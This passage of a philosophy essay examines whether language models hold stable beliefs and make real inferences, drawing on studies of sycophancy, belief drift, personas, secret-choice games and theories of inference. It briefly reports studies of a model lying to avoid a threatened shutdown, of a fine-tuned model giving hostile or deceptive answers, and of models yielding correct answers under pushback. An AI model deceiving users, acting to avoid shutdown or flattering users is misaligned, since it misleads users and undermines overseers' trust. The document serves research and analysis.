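Some changes of answer are improvements. Huang and Zhang also used arithmetic problems, where they could check which answers were right. Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote out calculations in 15% of its replies without pushback, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback, and most of these recalculations reached the correct answer. Claude Haiku 4.5 mostly changed its answer without recalculating, and after a contrary opinion it gave up right answers more readily than wrong ones. Simply counting changed answers would miss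 this difference. Sonnet 4.6 responded sensibly, because a challenge is a good reason to check an answer even when it gives no reason to change it.

Huang and Zhang inserted into the conversation a moral verdict that the model had given in only a minority of its 21 samples. When the user then disagreed, nine of the ten models returned to their usual verdict far more often than they did without the user's line, by 32.5 to 76.8 points. What the line said made little difference. Huang and Zhang interpret this as the models returning to their own distribution rather than deferring to the user. We would expect this if the models had a stable tendency that one unlikely sample had not erased.

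But the models were somewhat more likely to give an unlikely answer again if it was already in the conversation. When the conversation contained only that answer, with no rationale or objection, they returned to their usual answer about half as often as they would have if they had ignored it. Adding a written rationale reduced this to about 40%.

A stable believer should resist pushback and also correct its errors when given evidence. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (Ma, Zou and colleagues, 2026) measured both in four small open models. When a model had answered correctly and the user suggested a wrong answer, it gave way between 17% and 74% of the time, depending on the model. When it had answered wrongly and received a reference note with the relevant evidence, it corrected itself 54% to 64% of the time. Presenting the same note as the user's own opinion lowered the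 correction rate by 7 to 15 points. Some drop seems reasonable, since a user's opinion is weaker evidence than a reference work.

Ma and colleagues then trained the models to keep correct answers under pressure. On one set of fact-checking questions, this training made Llama 3.1 8B give way 33 points less often, but it also made the model correct itself 49 to 54 points less often when it saw good evidence. Training both skills together reduced this problem but did not remove it, and the parts of the network most responsible for the two behaviours overlapped considerably. Stronger models may do better. Imran, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?*, found that among models trained only to predict text, the larger and more capable ones came closer to following the theorem when responding to evidence.

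*No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) reports that, after bare pushback, two other small models abandoned 42% and 43% of their right answers for wrong ones but corrected only 12.5% and 14% of their wrong ones. If the pushback had mainly led them to check their work, we would expect the opposite pattern.

A model that gives way under challenge may not have changed its conclusion, just as people sometimes say "fine, you're right" to end an argument without changing their minds. *The Chain Holds, the Answer Folds* (2026) reports, mainly in models of the Qwen3 family, that under repeated pressure a model's chain of thought sometimes still reached the right conclusion while its final answer changed to a wrong one. In such cases the changed answer is weak evidence about what the model had concluded, and better evidence that the conclusion no longer controlled what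 the model told the user. This matters on any account that requires beliefs to guide behaviour.

### Coherent change and drift

A model's own earlier answers can also affect its later ones. If a model has just answered that the mill came later, that answer is now part of the prefix, though it is no new evidence about the mill. Probability theory supplies a test of coherence here that doesn't require knowing the right answer. Under the *martingale condition*, the credence an agent expects to have later equals the credence it has now:

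E[later credence | everything known now] = present credence

Someone who is 70% sure of something but expects to be, on average, 78% sure after reading the next page already has grounds for being 78% sure.

Suppose a model gives answer A a probability of 0.70 and answer B 0.30. It samples one of them and is then asked the question again with its first answer in its context. The invented figures below show three ways its probability for A might change.

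| | After answering A (70% of runs) | After answering B (30% of runs) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coherent change | 0.85 | 0.35 | 0.70 |
| Drift | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.78 |
| Lock-in | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 |

The first average is 0.7 × 0.85 + 0.3 × 0.35 = 0.70, so the condition holds. In the second row the average is 0.78, so the model's probability for A rises predictably without any new evidence. The third row also meets the condition, even though each run keeps repeating whichever answer the sampler drew first. The condition therefore rules out predictable change but lets the model's probability depend on chance. A model whose probability stayed at 0.70 whatever it had answered would also meet the condition. We would expect a settled credence to behave this way, since a random draw is no evidence about a mill.

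*From Drift to Coherence* applies this test to multiple-choice questions. In a method the researchers call *prompted predictive resampling*, they prompted Llama 3.1 8B to answer the same question repeatedly, one letter per line, with each answer conditioned on all the earlier ones. At each step they read the probability of every option directly from the model's scores. On a commonsense question, the average probabilities across many sequences shifted during roughly the first five answers, which violates the condition, and then levelled off. The researchers point out that levelling off is necessary for coherence but doesn't prove it. For instance, the probability of A could keep rising in some sequences and falling in others, leaving the average unchanged.

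They suggest that the accumulated answers give the model a summary of its own uncertainty, and that the point where the probabilities settle reveals a coherent belief the model can't express right away. Their accuracy figures make this doubtful. On a set of common-sense questions, the settled answers were right 50% of the time, compared with 78% when they asked the model once. When they began with five answers from ordinary runs in the prompt, the early drift largely disappeared and accuracy returned to 78%. Where the probabilities settle therefore depends on how the sequence begins, so settling alone doesn't show that the model has found its real opinion. The tests covered only two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters.

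*Martingale Score* (2025) uses the same condition to measure stubbornness. If an agent's beliefs change coherently, its present credence doesn't predict the direction of the next change. The measure fits a straight line relating each change in a model's stated credence to its starting credence. If credences of 0.7 rise to 0.75 on average after further reasoning, and credences of 0.3 fall to 0.25, the line has a slope of 0.25, a sign that the model tends to become surer of whatever it already favoured.

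### Consistency as the text grows

A model that gives the same answer later in a conversation may have kept its belief, or it may have worked out the answer again. The sixteen doctors example raised the same difficulty for Smolin and Wilder's results. *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models* (Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues, 2026) uses multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct, and compares models' beliefs before and after the text grows longer. Because every option is correct, a model's skill at finding the right answer can't explain how consistent its beliefs are.

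Size alone did not make models more consistent. Further training on code and mathematical text improved consistency, but the models with this training also made more logical errors. Tsujimura and colleagues conclude that consistent beliefs and surface consistency in the text don't necessarily go together.

Text can also change a model's answer without challenging it or giving any reason to doubt it. Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, asked 21 open models whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true. They then asked again after giving the models 100 statements to take as true, all about invented things like the city of Norminsk. Models often withdrew more than half of the true statements they had accepted. They generally withdrew fewer when the added statements came from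 well-known fiction, such as one placing Bikini Bottom in the Pacific Ocean. The models may have taken the unfamiliar statements as a sign that the usual standards of truth no longer applied, which would make the change a misreading of the task more than a loss of belief.

*Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models* (2025) reports shifts in more ordinary use. GPT-5's stated beliefs and behaviour changed considerably after debate and persuasion, while Claude Sonnet 4 was more susceptible to gradual change as it read and did research. A change in either stated beliefs or behaviour did not always come with a matching change in the other. None of this text altered the weights, so a new conversation with the same model would begin without these changes.

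## Whether a belief belongs to the model, the conversation or one branch

The claim that a model contradicts itself assumes that one thing holds both answers. If one historian dates the village mill before 1700 and another dates it after, they disagree, but neither is inconsistent. Two runs of a language model might be like the two historians, or like one historian who gives different dates on Monday and Tuesday. Suppose two people each open a new chat, ask the same question about the mill and get opposite answers. The verdict depends on what holds the belief:

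| If beliefs belong to | The opposite answers come from |
|---|---|
| the model's weights | one believer, who is inconsistent or undecided |
| the conversation | two believers, each consistent |
| the character in the conversation | two similar believers, each consistent |
| a persona that recurs across conversations | one inconsistent believer, if both chats have the same persona |
| a single branch | two believers, each consistent |

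### The weights or the conversation

Every run of a model uses the same weights. If a model names Paris as the capital of France in a million separate chats, the simplest explanation is that training stored the fact once, in the weights. Goldstein and Levinstein also argue that language models meet several philosophical theories' conditions for representing the world.

In *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, the philosopher David Chalmers argues that beliefs belong to something other than the model. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, list his three objections to the model as the holder. The first is that a model is an abstract mathematical function, which need not be running anywhere. The second is that it doesn't change during a conversation. The third is that its behaviour varies so much between contexts that no coherent set of beliefs fits all of it. The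 third objection has little force for the belief that Paris is the capital of France, because the behaviour hardly varies there. The second is harder to answer, because if a user mentions that her dog's name is Biscuit, the chatbot can use the name ten messages later, although its weights haven't changed.

Chalmers uses the term *quasi-belief* to avoid settling what real belief requires. *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors* (Congdon, 2025) quotes his definition, on which a system has a quasi-belief that P if we can interpret its behaviour as that of something that believes P. Chalmers grants that this condition is easy to meet, since even a robot vacuum cleaner with a map has quasi-beliefs.

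Chalmers thinks a chatbot's quasi-beliefs belong to a *thread*, which is a series of processing steps, each the *successor* of the last. A step is the successor of the one before because the server receives the history of the conversation so far when it processes a message. Running the steps on different machines doesn't make the thread unreal. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors* repeats Chalmers's comparison with an online shopping cart, which also runs on machines around the world.

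A thread can even survive a change of model partway through a conversation, though Beckmann and Butlin disagree. As a model processes text, it stores numbers for each token and uses them to process later tokens. These numbers can carry something like an intention. When Claude had to rhyme with "grab it", for instance, researchers found a representation of "rabbit" in its activations before it began the line. If another model took over two words into the line, it would have to build its own representations from the transcript, and it might aim for "habit" instead. Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession. They see no comparable break when the same model moves to another server, because it rebuilds almost exactly the same numbers.

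Whichever version is right, beliefs in separate chats belong to separate holders, so only a conflict within one chat counts as a contradiction. Such conflicts are easy to produce. Congdon points out that a user can immediately reverse a chatbot's quasi-beliefs by telling it to act as a villain.

### Characters and personas

If a model plays both a villain and a helpful assistant in one conversation, each character might have its own beliefs. In *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, Keeling and Street (2026) defend the view that the characters people meet in chatbots have beliefs of their own. They argue against the philosopher Jonathan Birch, who thinks that a lasting conversation partner is an illusion. Each step of a chat is a separate event, perhaps in a different data centre, and Birch holds that a textual record doesn't connect these events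 closely enough to sustain one mind.

Keeling and Street reply to Birch that a character arises in the exchange between user and model, as each tries to predict the other, so it doesn't have to be inside any one machine. They rely on Daniel Dennett's idea of a *real pattern*, which is a pattern that allows a shorter description of the data than listing every detail. In the Game of Life, a computer simulation on a grid, a shape called a glider moves across the screen, and anyone who knows this can predict the cells without calculating each one. Similarly, a user can predict a chatbot's next reply far more easily from "the assistant thinks the mill came later and wants to be helpful" than from a calculation with billions of weights. For an interpretationist of Dennett's kind, that is enough for the character to have beliefs.

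Easy prediction doesn't always justify attributing beliefs to a character, as Keeling and Street's example of a Dungeons and Dragons game shows. Roberta plays a ruthless queen and Callum plays a bard. The queen's supposed beliefs help to predict what Roberta will say, but the two players' minds explain the whole game, so there is no need to suppose that the queen and the bard have minds too. Keeling and Street deny that a chatbot's character is redundant in this way. Their case therefore depends on there being no believer behind the character. If the weights hold beliefs and produce the assistant's lines as Roberta produces the queen's, attributing separate beliefs to the character explains nothing more.

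Real patterns may also extend beyond a single conversation. Smolin and Wilder predicted a model's answers across separate runs from a single number for each case, though evidence from the same branch usually predicted them better. If a pattern counts as real when it is useful for prediction, both the pattern across runs and the pattern within a branch may qualify.

Beckmann and Butlin suggest that *personas* have a basis inside the network. They use the word for a stable profile of values, traits and beliefs that a model can return to, such as the helpful assistant that chatbot companies train. In work they review, researchers trained GPT-4o to write insecure code, and it then gave hostile or deceptive answers to half of a set of unrelated questions. Other teams traced this kind of change to particular directions in models' activations.

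Beckmann and Butlin also ran a small experiment. They gave Qwen3 32B a conversation in which the chatbot had gradually come to describe itself as conscious. When they asked it "who are you?" ten times, it called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time. They then altered the numbers stored for the model's own past words, without changing the text, and it called itself a "language model" all ten times. The experiment covered only one model and one conversation, but it suggests that a persona persists partly through those stored numbers.

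A persona could be a separate believer in each conversation, or one believer that is present wherever the persona is active. Beckmann and Butlin leave both options open. They admit that the second allows one mind to believe P in one chat and not-P in another, for example when two users describe inconsistent news events. They find this no stranger than a person believing different things at different times, because in both cases different experiences explain the different beliefs. That reply doesn't apply to the mill example, where the two users asked the same question in the same words and the only difference is which token the sampler drew. The 1,003 example falls between the news and mill cases, since one branch has found a factor that the other missed.

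### Thinking of an object

Shanahan and colleagues' game of twenty questions supports a more radical answer, that a chatbot has no single character who could hold the belief. Suppose the chatbot says it has thought of an object, and its answers establish that the object is edible, grows on trees and isn't a citrus fruit. When the user gives up, the chatbot says the object was an apple. When the user regenerates that reply, the chatbot says it was a pear, which fits the earlier answers just as well.

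Shanahan and colleagues describe the apple, the pear and everything else that fits as being in *superposition*. The word comes from quantum physics, but here it means only a probability distribution over possibilities, which shrinks with each answer. They then extend the idea from objects to characters. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. If the chatbot had fixed on an object and reported it faithfully, every regenerated reply would name the same object.
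2. Regenerated replies sometimes name different objects.
3. So the chatbot had not fixed on an object that it then reported.
4. The character a chatbot plays is like the object, in that the text so far narrows the possibilities without settling on one.
5. So a chatbot is better described as a distribution over characters than as a single character.

The switch from apple to pear could mean that the model had stored no choice, or only that it didn't use the choice it had stored. Kocakir and Ugurdag (2026) explain in *Remembering a Number Without Revealing It* that the numbers a model stores during a conversation depend entirely on its weights and the text, so it can't pick an object at random and remember it without writing it down somewhere.

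When asked to think of a fruit, the model might still represent an apple every time, much as Claude represented a rabbit before writing the word. But that representation would be the same before both final replies, so it can't explain why one of them named a pear. Regeneration therefore shows that no stored choice controlled the answer, but it doesn't show whether the model had stored one. To find out, researchers would have to look for the choice in the activations.

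*LLMs Can't Play Hangman* (Baldelli, Zouaq and colleagues, 2026) proves a related limit. If a conversation fits both "apple" and "pear", a model that sees only the conversation has the same probabilities for its next answer whichever word is the secret. When the two secrets call for different answers, the model can't be reliably right for both. The proof assumes that the secret could have been different while the text stayed the same. A model that always chose "apple" would avoid this limit, because the text would then determine the secret, even though the user couldn't work it out.

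### Tests with unstated choices

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *On the Failure of Latent State Persistence in Large Language Models*, told 17 models to think of a whole number from 1 to 10 and then asked, in separate runs, whether it was 1, whether it was 2 and so on, with 200 runs for each number. If a model picks one number and answers honestly, its rates of "yes" must add up to 1, even if it picks a different number each time. For 11 of the models the total was below 0.05, which means they almost always answered "no". This is likely because any one guess is probably wrong, so "no" is the safer reply.

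An August 2024 version of GPT-4o came close to having a favourite number. It said "yes" to seven in about 90% of runs at a temperature of 0.1, but in only about 60% at temperature 1. At the lower temperature, its "yes" rates for all the numbers added up to 0.985. A total near 1 does not prove that the model stored a choice, since a model that had chosen nothing but said "yes" to every number a tenth of the time would also reach it.

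Contradictions don't prove that the model hasn't made a choice, either. In another of Huang and colleagues' games, GPT-4o had to think of an object and compare it with others, answering questions such as whether it was heavier than an elephant. It answered 250 questions without contradicting itself in 13.5% of games. When the researchers told it which object to use and gave it the correct rankings by weight, size and so on, the figure rose only to 27.5%. Most games still failed even though the model didn't have to remember a choice, so poor reasoning must explain many of the contradictions.

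In *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested whether models keep to a secret choice throughout a game. They told models to pick one of ten candidates in secret. After every turn, they copied the conversation into a side branch and asked there which candidate the model had selected. GPT-4o changed its target on 43% of turns when the candidates were numbers and on 23% when they were objects. The temperature was zero, so random sampling can't explain the changes. The model apparently worked out a new target from the text as each question and answer altered it. Reasoning did not reliably help. It raised DeepSeek-V3.1's rate of changes from 38% to 54% with numbers, but lowered it from 38% to 27% with objects.

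Shanahan and colleagues' description also assumes that a chatbot's improvised answers will fit together. Kocakir and Ugurdag simulated an ideal improviser in a game where one player guesses another's secret five-digit number and learns how many digits are right. The improviser had no secret, but always answered as if it held one of the numbers that fit its earlier answers. Its games lasted 5.92 guesses on average, the same as games with a real secret, so a player could not have told from the results whether there was a secret.

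ChatGPT Voice fell well short of this ideal. Kocakir and Ugurdag played five games with it in November 2026. Each time, it said it had chosen a number, then contradicted itself by the seventh turn. In one game, its first six answers left only 73685 possible, but when the player guessed that number, ChatGPT said that just two digits were in the right place. When asked for its number at the end, it named one that didn't fit its answers in four games and said it had forgotten in the fifth. Five games are a small sample, but "superposition" seems too orderly a word for this behaviour. *The Artificial Self* also describes AI systems readily claiming hidden choices that don't exist.

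Models keep to a secret choice much more consistently when they can keep a private record of it. Baldelli and colleagues had four open reasoning models host Hangman, in which the host thinks of a word and the player guesses its letters. After four turns, they split the conversation into branches. In one, they asked for the secret word. In the others, they asked whether it was a particular word that fitted the letters so far. A model passed if it confirmed the word it had given in the first branch and rejected the rest. The models passed 2% to 12% of the time when their earlier reasoning was deleted after each turn, as it is in many chat services, and 82% to 98% of the time when it was kept. Short private notes that the models rewrote every turn worked about as well, with pass rates of 76% to 100%.

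When the models played a patient with a secret illness, the benefit of keeping the reasoning varied more between them. Pass rates ranged from 16% to 82% with it and from 2% to 26% without it. The weakest model, Qwen3 32B, often failed because it revealed the illness. Private text can clearly still hold a choice, as Shanahan and colleagues predicted in a footnote. Some newer services can keep such text in ordinary use. According to Kocakir and Ugurdag, recent Claude models keep their earlier reasoning by default, and OpenAI lets developers keep it too.

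A choice written this way belongs to the conversation. Every later continuation has the word in its prefix, so regenerating a later reply should not change the choice. A new game may well produce a different word, since the models chose different words on different runs.

The same answers can look like deception or like the absence of any choice, depending on whether we attribute them all to one agent. Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026), in *Lying to Win*, also split a game of twenty questions into branches and asked about a different object in each. If a model answered "no" in every branch, they counted it as deceiving the user. This never happened in ordinary games, but Qwen3-235B did it in 42% of games when it was told that losing would mean being shut down. Huang and colleagues saw much the same denials and concluded that their models had no number in mind. Marioriyad and colleagues,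 however, required the model to write down its selected object on every turn. If the shared text lists "apple" as the selected object, a branch in which the model denies choosing an apple contradicts the text before it, and that branch alone is enough to show the lie. Without such a record, denials in separate branches would show a lie only if the same agent gave them all.

These experiments support the first three steps of the argument from twenty questions, but the comparison between objects and characters is weaker. The secret object is arbitrary, because nothing in the request favours an apple over a pear. But training favours the helpful assistant over the villain, and truthful text strongly favours Paris over Lyon as the capital of France. How far a model is in "superposition" therefore depends on the question, and the date of the mill is much more like the secret object than the capital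 of France is.

### Keeping both replies

In September 2025, OpenAI began letting ChatGPT users branch a conversation at any message and keep both versions, according to Ars Technica's *ChatGPT's new branching feature is a good reminder* (2025). Suppose a user has spent an hour discussing the village with a chatbot when one reply dates the mill after 1700. The user branches the conversation just before that reply, asks again and gets a date before 1700. Both conversations stay open, and each contains the whole first hour. Is each of them the chatbot that the user was talking to?

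The human version of this puzzle is a philosophical thought experiment called *fission*. Surgeons transplant the two halves of someone's brain into two bodies, and both patients wake up with the original person's memories and character. They can't both be the original, because they are two people and the original was one, but neither has the better claim. Derek Parfit concluded that what matters in such cases is psychological continuity rather than identity. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of connections such as memories, lasting beliefs and intentions that a person later carries out, and both patients have it with the original. *Never forget where you came from* (Moore and Gottlieb) summarises a related case of Parfit's, the Branch Line, in which a copy of me is not me but gives me just as much reason for concern as my own future does.

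David Lewis answered instead that there were two people all along, who shared everything before the operation as two roads can share a stretch. Chalmers's definition of a thread fits this view. The last step before the fork has two successors, so the branched conversation contains two threads that share the first hour. Neither thread includes both dates, so neither is inconsistent.

Parfit's approach is more useful for deciding what each branch believes, because it focuses on what carries over from the shared conversation. Suppose the chatbot said during the first hour that the mill burned down in 1690. The branch that puts the first mill after 1700 then conflicts with an earlier statement in its own history, whatever happens in the other branch. If nothing in the first hour bears on the date, the branches only disagree with each other. If the user pasted one branch's reply into the other,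 both dates would be in one conversation, and the chatbot would have to choose between them or explain the conflict.

If belief belongs to the weights or to a recurring persona, the same believer is present in both branches. Its survival is therefore not a puzzle, but it has given two different dates for the same mill.

### If every branch is its own believer

The remaining option is to treat each branch as a separate believer from the start. Shanahan's *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) points out that a pause of any length between two tokens makes no difference to a model's output, which weakens the idea that a continuous process unites a whole conversation. Congdon suggests that threads, if they exist at all, exist at the level of single tokens. A branch is a less extreme choice than a single token, because it contains one line of reasoning and the answer that follows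 it. Smolin and Wilder found that the sampled reasoning explained about half of the variance in stated probabilities, which gives some reason to treat branches separately.

Like treating every run as a new agent, this view makes stability across repeated runs trivial. No pattern of answers could count against stability, so even a program that prints "heads" or "tails" at random would produce only perfectly stable believers.

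A defender can correctly reply that a branch may still fail other tests, by dropping its answer when a user objects or contradicting it three paragraphs later. But measuring such a tendency usually takes several continuations from the same point, and each continuation is a new branch. Luo and colleagues' side questions, for example, are evidence about the main conversation only if the side branch belongs to the same believer. Anyone who treats each branch as a separate believer has to give up this kind of evidence.

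Dividing the answers among several believers also leaves the original problem unsolved. Before any sampling, there is one instance, consisting of the weights and the question about the mill. If that instance has a belief about the date, the belief exists before the branches do. The 70/30 split is evidence about that instance, and it suggests that the instance has no settled view, regardless of who holds the answers afterwards. A branch can still acquire a belief that the instance lacked at the start. In the 1,003 example, one branch finds that 17 is a factor, and from then on its text contains a reason for answering no. When a branch dates the mill, its text gains the date but no reason for it.

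## What reasoning and commitment require

In the branch that tries 17, the model's text contains a proof that 1,003 is not prime. But someone can write out a proof without reasoning, for example by copying it in a language they can't read. Philosophers therefore distinguish an argument, a set of statements with some marked as premises and one as the conclusion, from an inference. Boghossian (2019), in *Inference, Agency, and Responsibility*, uses "inference" for the psychological step from one belief to another. The branch clearly contains an argument, but whether the model makes an inference depends on what that step involves.

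### Taking the premises to support the conclusion

One thought can cause another without any inference. Boghossian (2012), in *What is inference?*, gives the example of a habitual depressive who thinks "I am having so much fun", which regularly causes the thought that the world is full of suffering. According to Boghossian, the depressive doesn't infer the second thought from the first because he doesn't regard the fun as evidence of the suffering. This leads to the *taking condition*, which is that someone who makes an inference must take the premises to support the conclusion and must draw the conclusion because of that.

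Boghossian's main reason for the condition is that reasoning is something people do, with the aim of working out what follows from what they believe. The condition also explains why some inferences seem impossible. Someone who doesn't know the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem can't infer it directly from the basic axioms of arithmetic, because they can't see the axioms as supporting it. A language model can easily write "Given the axioms, it follows that Fermat's Last Theorem is true", but on this account writing the sentence would not be enough to make the inference.

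To count as reasoning in the branch that finds the factor, the model would have to represent the factorisation as showing that 1,003 isn't prime, and this representation would have to help cause it to write "not prime". The word "so" in the text is weak evidence of either condition. If a user asked why 1,003 isn't prime, the model would probably cite 17 × 59, but Boghossian denies that being ready to cite a reason makes it the reason one had. Someone's reason depends on what led them to the conclusion at the time, though their later explanation may be good evidence of it. With a language model, researchers can also test a stated reason by altering the chain of thought and resampling.

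The branch that stops at 13 is harder to describe in these terms, because from the same prefix the model carries on to 17 in 70% of runs. The model had no reason to carry on if it took the work so far to show that 1,003 is prime, and no reason to stop otherwise. At that point, the branches differ only in a random number. Perhaps taking the work to show this comes in degrees, or perhaps it begins only once the word "So" is in the text. If it begins then, it could help cause the words "1,003 is prime", but it came too late to cause the model to stop searching.

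Valaris also defends the condition in *What Reasoning Might Be*, and describes reasoning as ruling out ways the world might be. Trial division fits this description well. Each failed division rules out one way for 1,003 to have a factor, and finding that 17 divides it rules out every possibility in which it is prime. The other branch stops at 13, so it has not ruled out 17, 19, 23, 29 or 31 as a factor.

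Valaris adds that taking must itself be open to criticism. Suppose Tom believes that demons mark people who are about to die, sees spots on Bob's face and concludes that Bob will soon die. The spots happen to be a sign of advanced disease, so they support Tom's conclusion, but Tom isn't justified in thinking so. Similarly, a model that ruled out the primes up to 13 and then declared 1,009 prime would be right, but its grounds would be no better than they were for 1,003.

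### Inference without taking

Wright (2012), commenting on Boghossian's account, recommended dropping the taking condition. McHugh and Way (2016), in *Against the Taking Condition*, explain why it is hard to say what taking could be. Suppose taking is a belief, such as the belief that having 17 as a factor supports the conclusion that 1,003 isn't prime. If this belief works as an extra premise, the thinker must take the larger set of premises to support the conclusion, which requires another belief, and so on. Lewis Carroll described this regress in 1895. A chain of thought that included every such belief would never reach an answer. At some point, a reasoner has to move from premises to conclusion without first writing or thinking that the move is a good one.

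Boghossian has tried to stop the regress. Smithies, in *Inference Without the Taking Condition*, discusses a later version of the account, on which taking is an intuition rather than a belief. Boghossian compares this to a tennis player's plan to hit a backhand if the ball comes to the left. The plan guides the player's stroke without further reasoning. Smithies replies that the player has to combine the plan with the belief that this ball is coming to the left, and that combining them is itself an inference, though a fast and unconscious one.

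The condition may also demand too much of reasoners. Smithies points out that a toddler who hears the front door and says "Dada!" seems to have worked out who is home, though the toddler presumably lacks the concept of one thing supporting another. Adults infer things in a similar way. You might go to bed wondering whether a friend will cancel a bike ride because of the weather forecast, and wake up knowing that they will.

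Unlike the toddler, a chatbot can discuss evidence and entailment at length, so it would be odd to deny that it reasons because it lacks the words. But it is unclear whether anything it can say about support affects the steps it takes. Dropping the taking condition removes this obstacle, but then we need another way to distinguish an inference from one sentence merely leading to another.

McHugh and Way accept a weaker condition. They think anyone who infers a conclusion from a premise is committed to the premise supporting the conclusion, in the sense that the inference is defensible only if the premise does support it. The thinker needn't have any thoughts about support. This helps to explain a phenomenon that Hlobil (2014), in *Against Boghossian, Wright and Broome on inference*, uses as a test for theories of inference. It would be very strange to say "17 divides 1,003, so 1,003 isn't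 prime, but having 17 as a factor is no reason to think 1,003 isn't prime". McHugh and Way agree that someone who reasoned like this would be irrational.

Under the weaker condition, the step in the branch that stops at 13 is defensible only if ruling out the primes up to 13 is enough to show that 1,003 is prime, which it isn't. But this assumes that the step is an inference, and the condition can't be used to establish that. McHugh and Way say that we are committed, in this weak sense, to the claim that everything we think is well supported.

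### Rules built into the system

In *Inferential Transitions*, Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum offer a positive account that avoids the regress. They define a *bare inferential transition* as a move from one structured representation to another that happens because the structure of the first fits a logical rule built into the system. One such rule is modus ponens, which leads from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q". A rule is built in if the system would follow it whenever nothing interferes. The system doesn't have to represent the rule, so it doesn't need a further rule for applying it.

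They cite an experiment in which people read a statement of the form "if P then Q" and then saw P for a twentieth of a second, too briefly to notice it. Flashing P made Q come to mind more readily, but flashing Q did not have the same effect on P, although the first statement had mentioned both. An association between P and Q should have worked in both directions, whereas modus ponens works only from P to Q.

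Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum also distinguish inference from association by how each can be changed. Someone who learns that bananas are really red will stop inferring that a banana is yellow. But if an experiment has taught someone to think of the exploding sun whenever they think of the American president, telling them the two are unrelated won't break the link. They would need to encounter one repeatedly without the other.

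On this account, the model may write "So 1,003 is prime" because it falsely believes that a number with no prime factor up to 13 is prime. The conclusion then follows from a false premise by modus ponens. Or the model may have learned an association, perhaps because "so it is prime" often follows a series of failed divisions in its training text. The 70% of runs that continue to 17 count against the false belief, because a model that held it would have no reason to continue. A researcher could test this further by adding a reminder that the search has to go up to 31. A model with a false belief about where to stop should then correct it, but a learned association might persist.

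The account allows for slips in reasoning. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum count a slip as a performance error if another system interferes or something goes wrong at a lower level, as when a blow to the head disrupts a train of thought. The sampler could reasonably count as another system, in which case a very unlikely draw would be a performance error. The fork after 13 isn't one, because the network itself makes "So" fairly likely.

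Their account also allows for a kind of taking. They imagine a logician who rejects modus ponens in theory but whose mind still follows it. Most people would endorse the step from "if P then Q" and "P" to "Q" if they thought about it, whereas the logician makes the step without endorsing it. In the branch that stops at 13, a model might be like the logician, because it might well answer no if asked in general terms whether checking the primes up to 13 is enough for a number above 1,000.

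Højer (2025), in *On the Notion that Language Models Reason*, doubts that language models follow logical rules at all, and proposes a way to measure how closely they come to doing so. Suppose a rule leads from a text x to a conclusion y. A model conforms to the rule if

κ(y | x) ≥ 1 − δ for every pair (x, y) that the rule connects

Here κ(y | x) is the probability that the model continues x with y, and δ is the permitted error. The inequality must also hold when logically irrelevant details of x change. In the invented example, every run that finds the factor 17 then answers "not prime", so δ could be zero for that one text. To conform to the rule, the model would have to do as well with other numbers and wordings.

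Højer argues that when models do conform to logic, they are reproducing regularities in their training data, because nothing in their design enforces logic. Quilty-Dunn and Mandelbaum's notion of a built-in rule is less demanding. It concerns what a system would do if nothing interfered, whether the rule came from an engineer, evolution or training. Højer's more important point is that irrelevant changes to a question can alter a model's conclusions. If a model reasons correctly about 1,003 but fails when the question mentions the weather, it is probably not responding to logical structure alone.

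### Reasons and mere causes

Smithies explains that inference is one kind of *basing*, the relation between a belief and the reason for which someone holds it. Basing requires more than a causal link between the two. Boghossian repeats an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, in which I see Aline, realise it is her, drop my coffee in surprise and notice that my shirt is stained. My belief that I see Aline helped cause my belief that my shirt is stained, but it isn't my reason for holding it.

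The problem arises even when one belief directly causes another. Smithies cites a case of John Turri's in which a neural malfunction makes a man's belief that his lettuce has wilted directly cause the belief that the Patriots will win twelve games. Adding the taking condition doesn't solve the problem, as Boghossian concedes. Suppose the depressive does regard his own fun as evidence of widespread suffering, and this taking sets off a belief that he is the King of Spain. It could just as easily trigger the belief about suffering by the same kind of accident. Smithies suspects that nobody can define inference in more basic terms.

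Causal influence is especially common in a language model, because every token in the prefix can affect the next-token distribution. When Andrews and Sarkar added a remark about a phone battery, it changed the probabilities that models gave for share prices, but nobody would say that the battery was a model's reason. To show that an answer is based on a chain of thought, we need to show that the chain affects the answer in the way its content would justify. If the factorisation is the model's reason for answering "not prime", then replacing it with "17 leaves a remainder" should lead the model to try 19 next, while rewording it should change nothing. This pattern would be good evidence that the answer is based on the factorisation, although an elaborate coincidence could also produce it.

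The mill example lacks even the causal link, because nothing the model writes beforehand affects the date it gives. If the model then writes "the parish records therefore suggest a later date", the records aren't its reason for that date.

### Statistical text and real inference

Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, deny that language models make real inferences. They focus on *abduction*, or inferring a likely explanation, as when someone sees a wet lawn and concludes that it has rained. Models often produce plausible explanations, but Floridi and colleagues argue that these come from learned associations between words, and that they look like reasoning because the training text contains human reasoning. On their view, a model asked to think step by step imitates how people set out their reasoning rather than deducing anything,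 and text of that form tends to end in correct answers.

Rothschild (2025), in *Language and Thought*, holds that models make inferences across a wide range of subjects, meaning that they regularly draw reasonably good conclusions without merely repeating what they have memorised. For example, when asked what would happen to an unopened roll of toilet paper on a table with one leg an inch too short, GPT-4o worked out which way the table would tilt and which way the roll would move. Rothschild argues that no training set could contain ready answers to all such questions, and that even choosing the right passage to repeat would often require a difficult inference.

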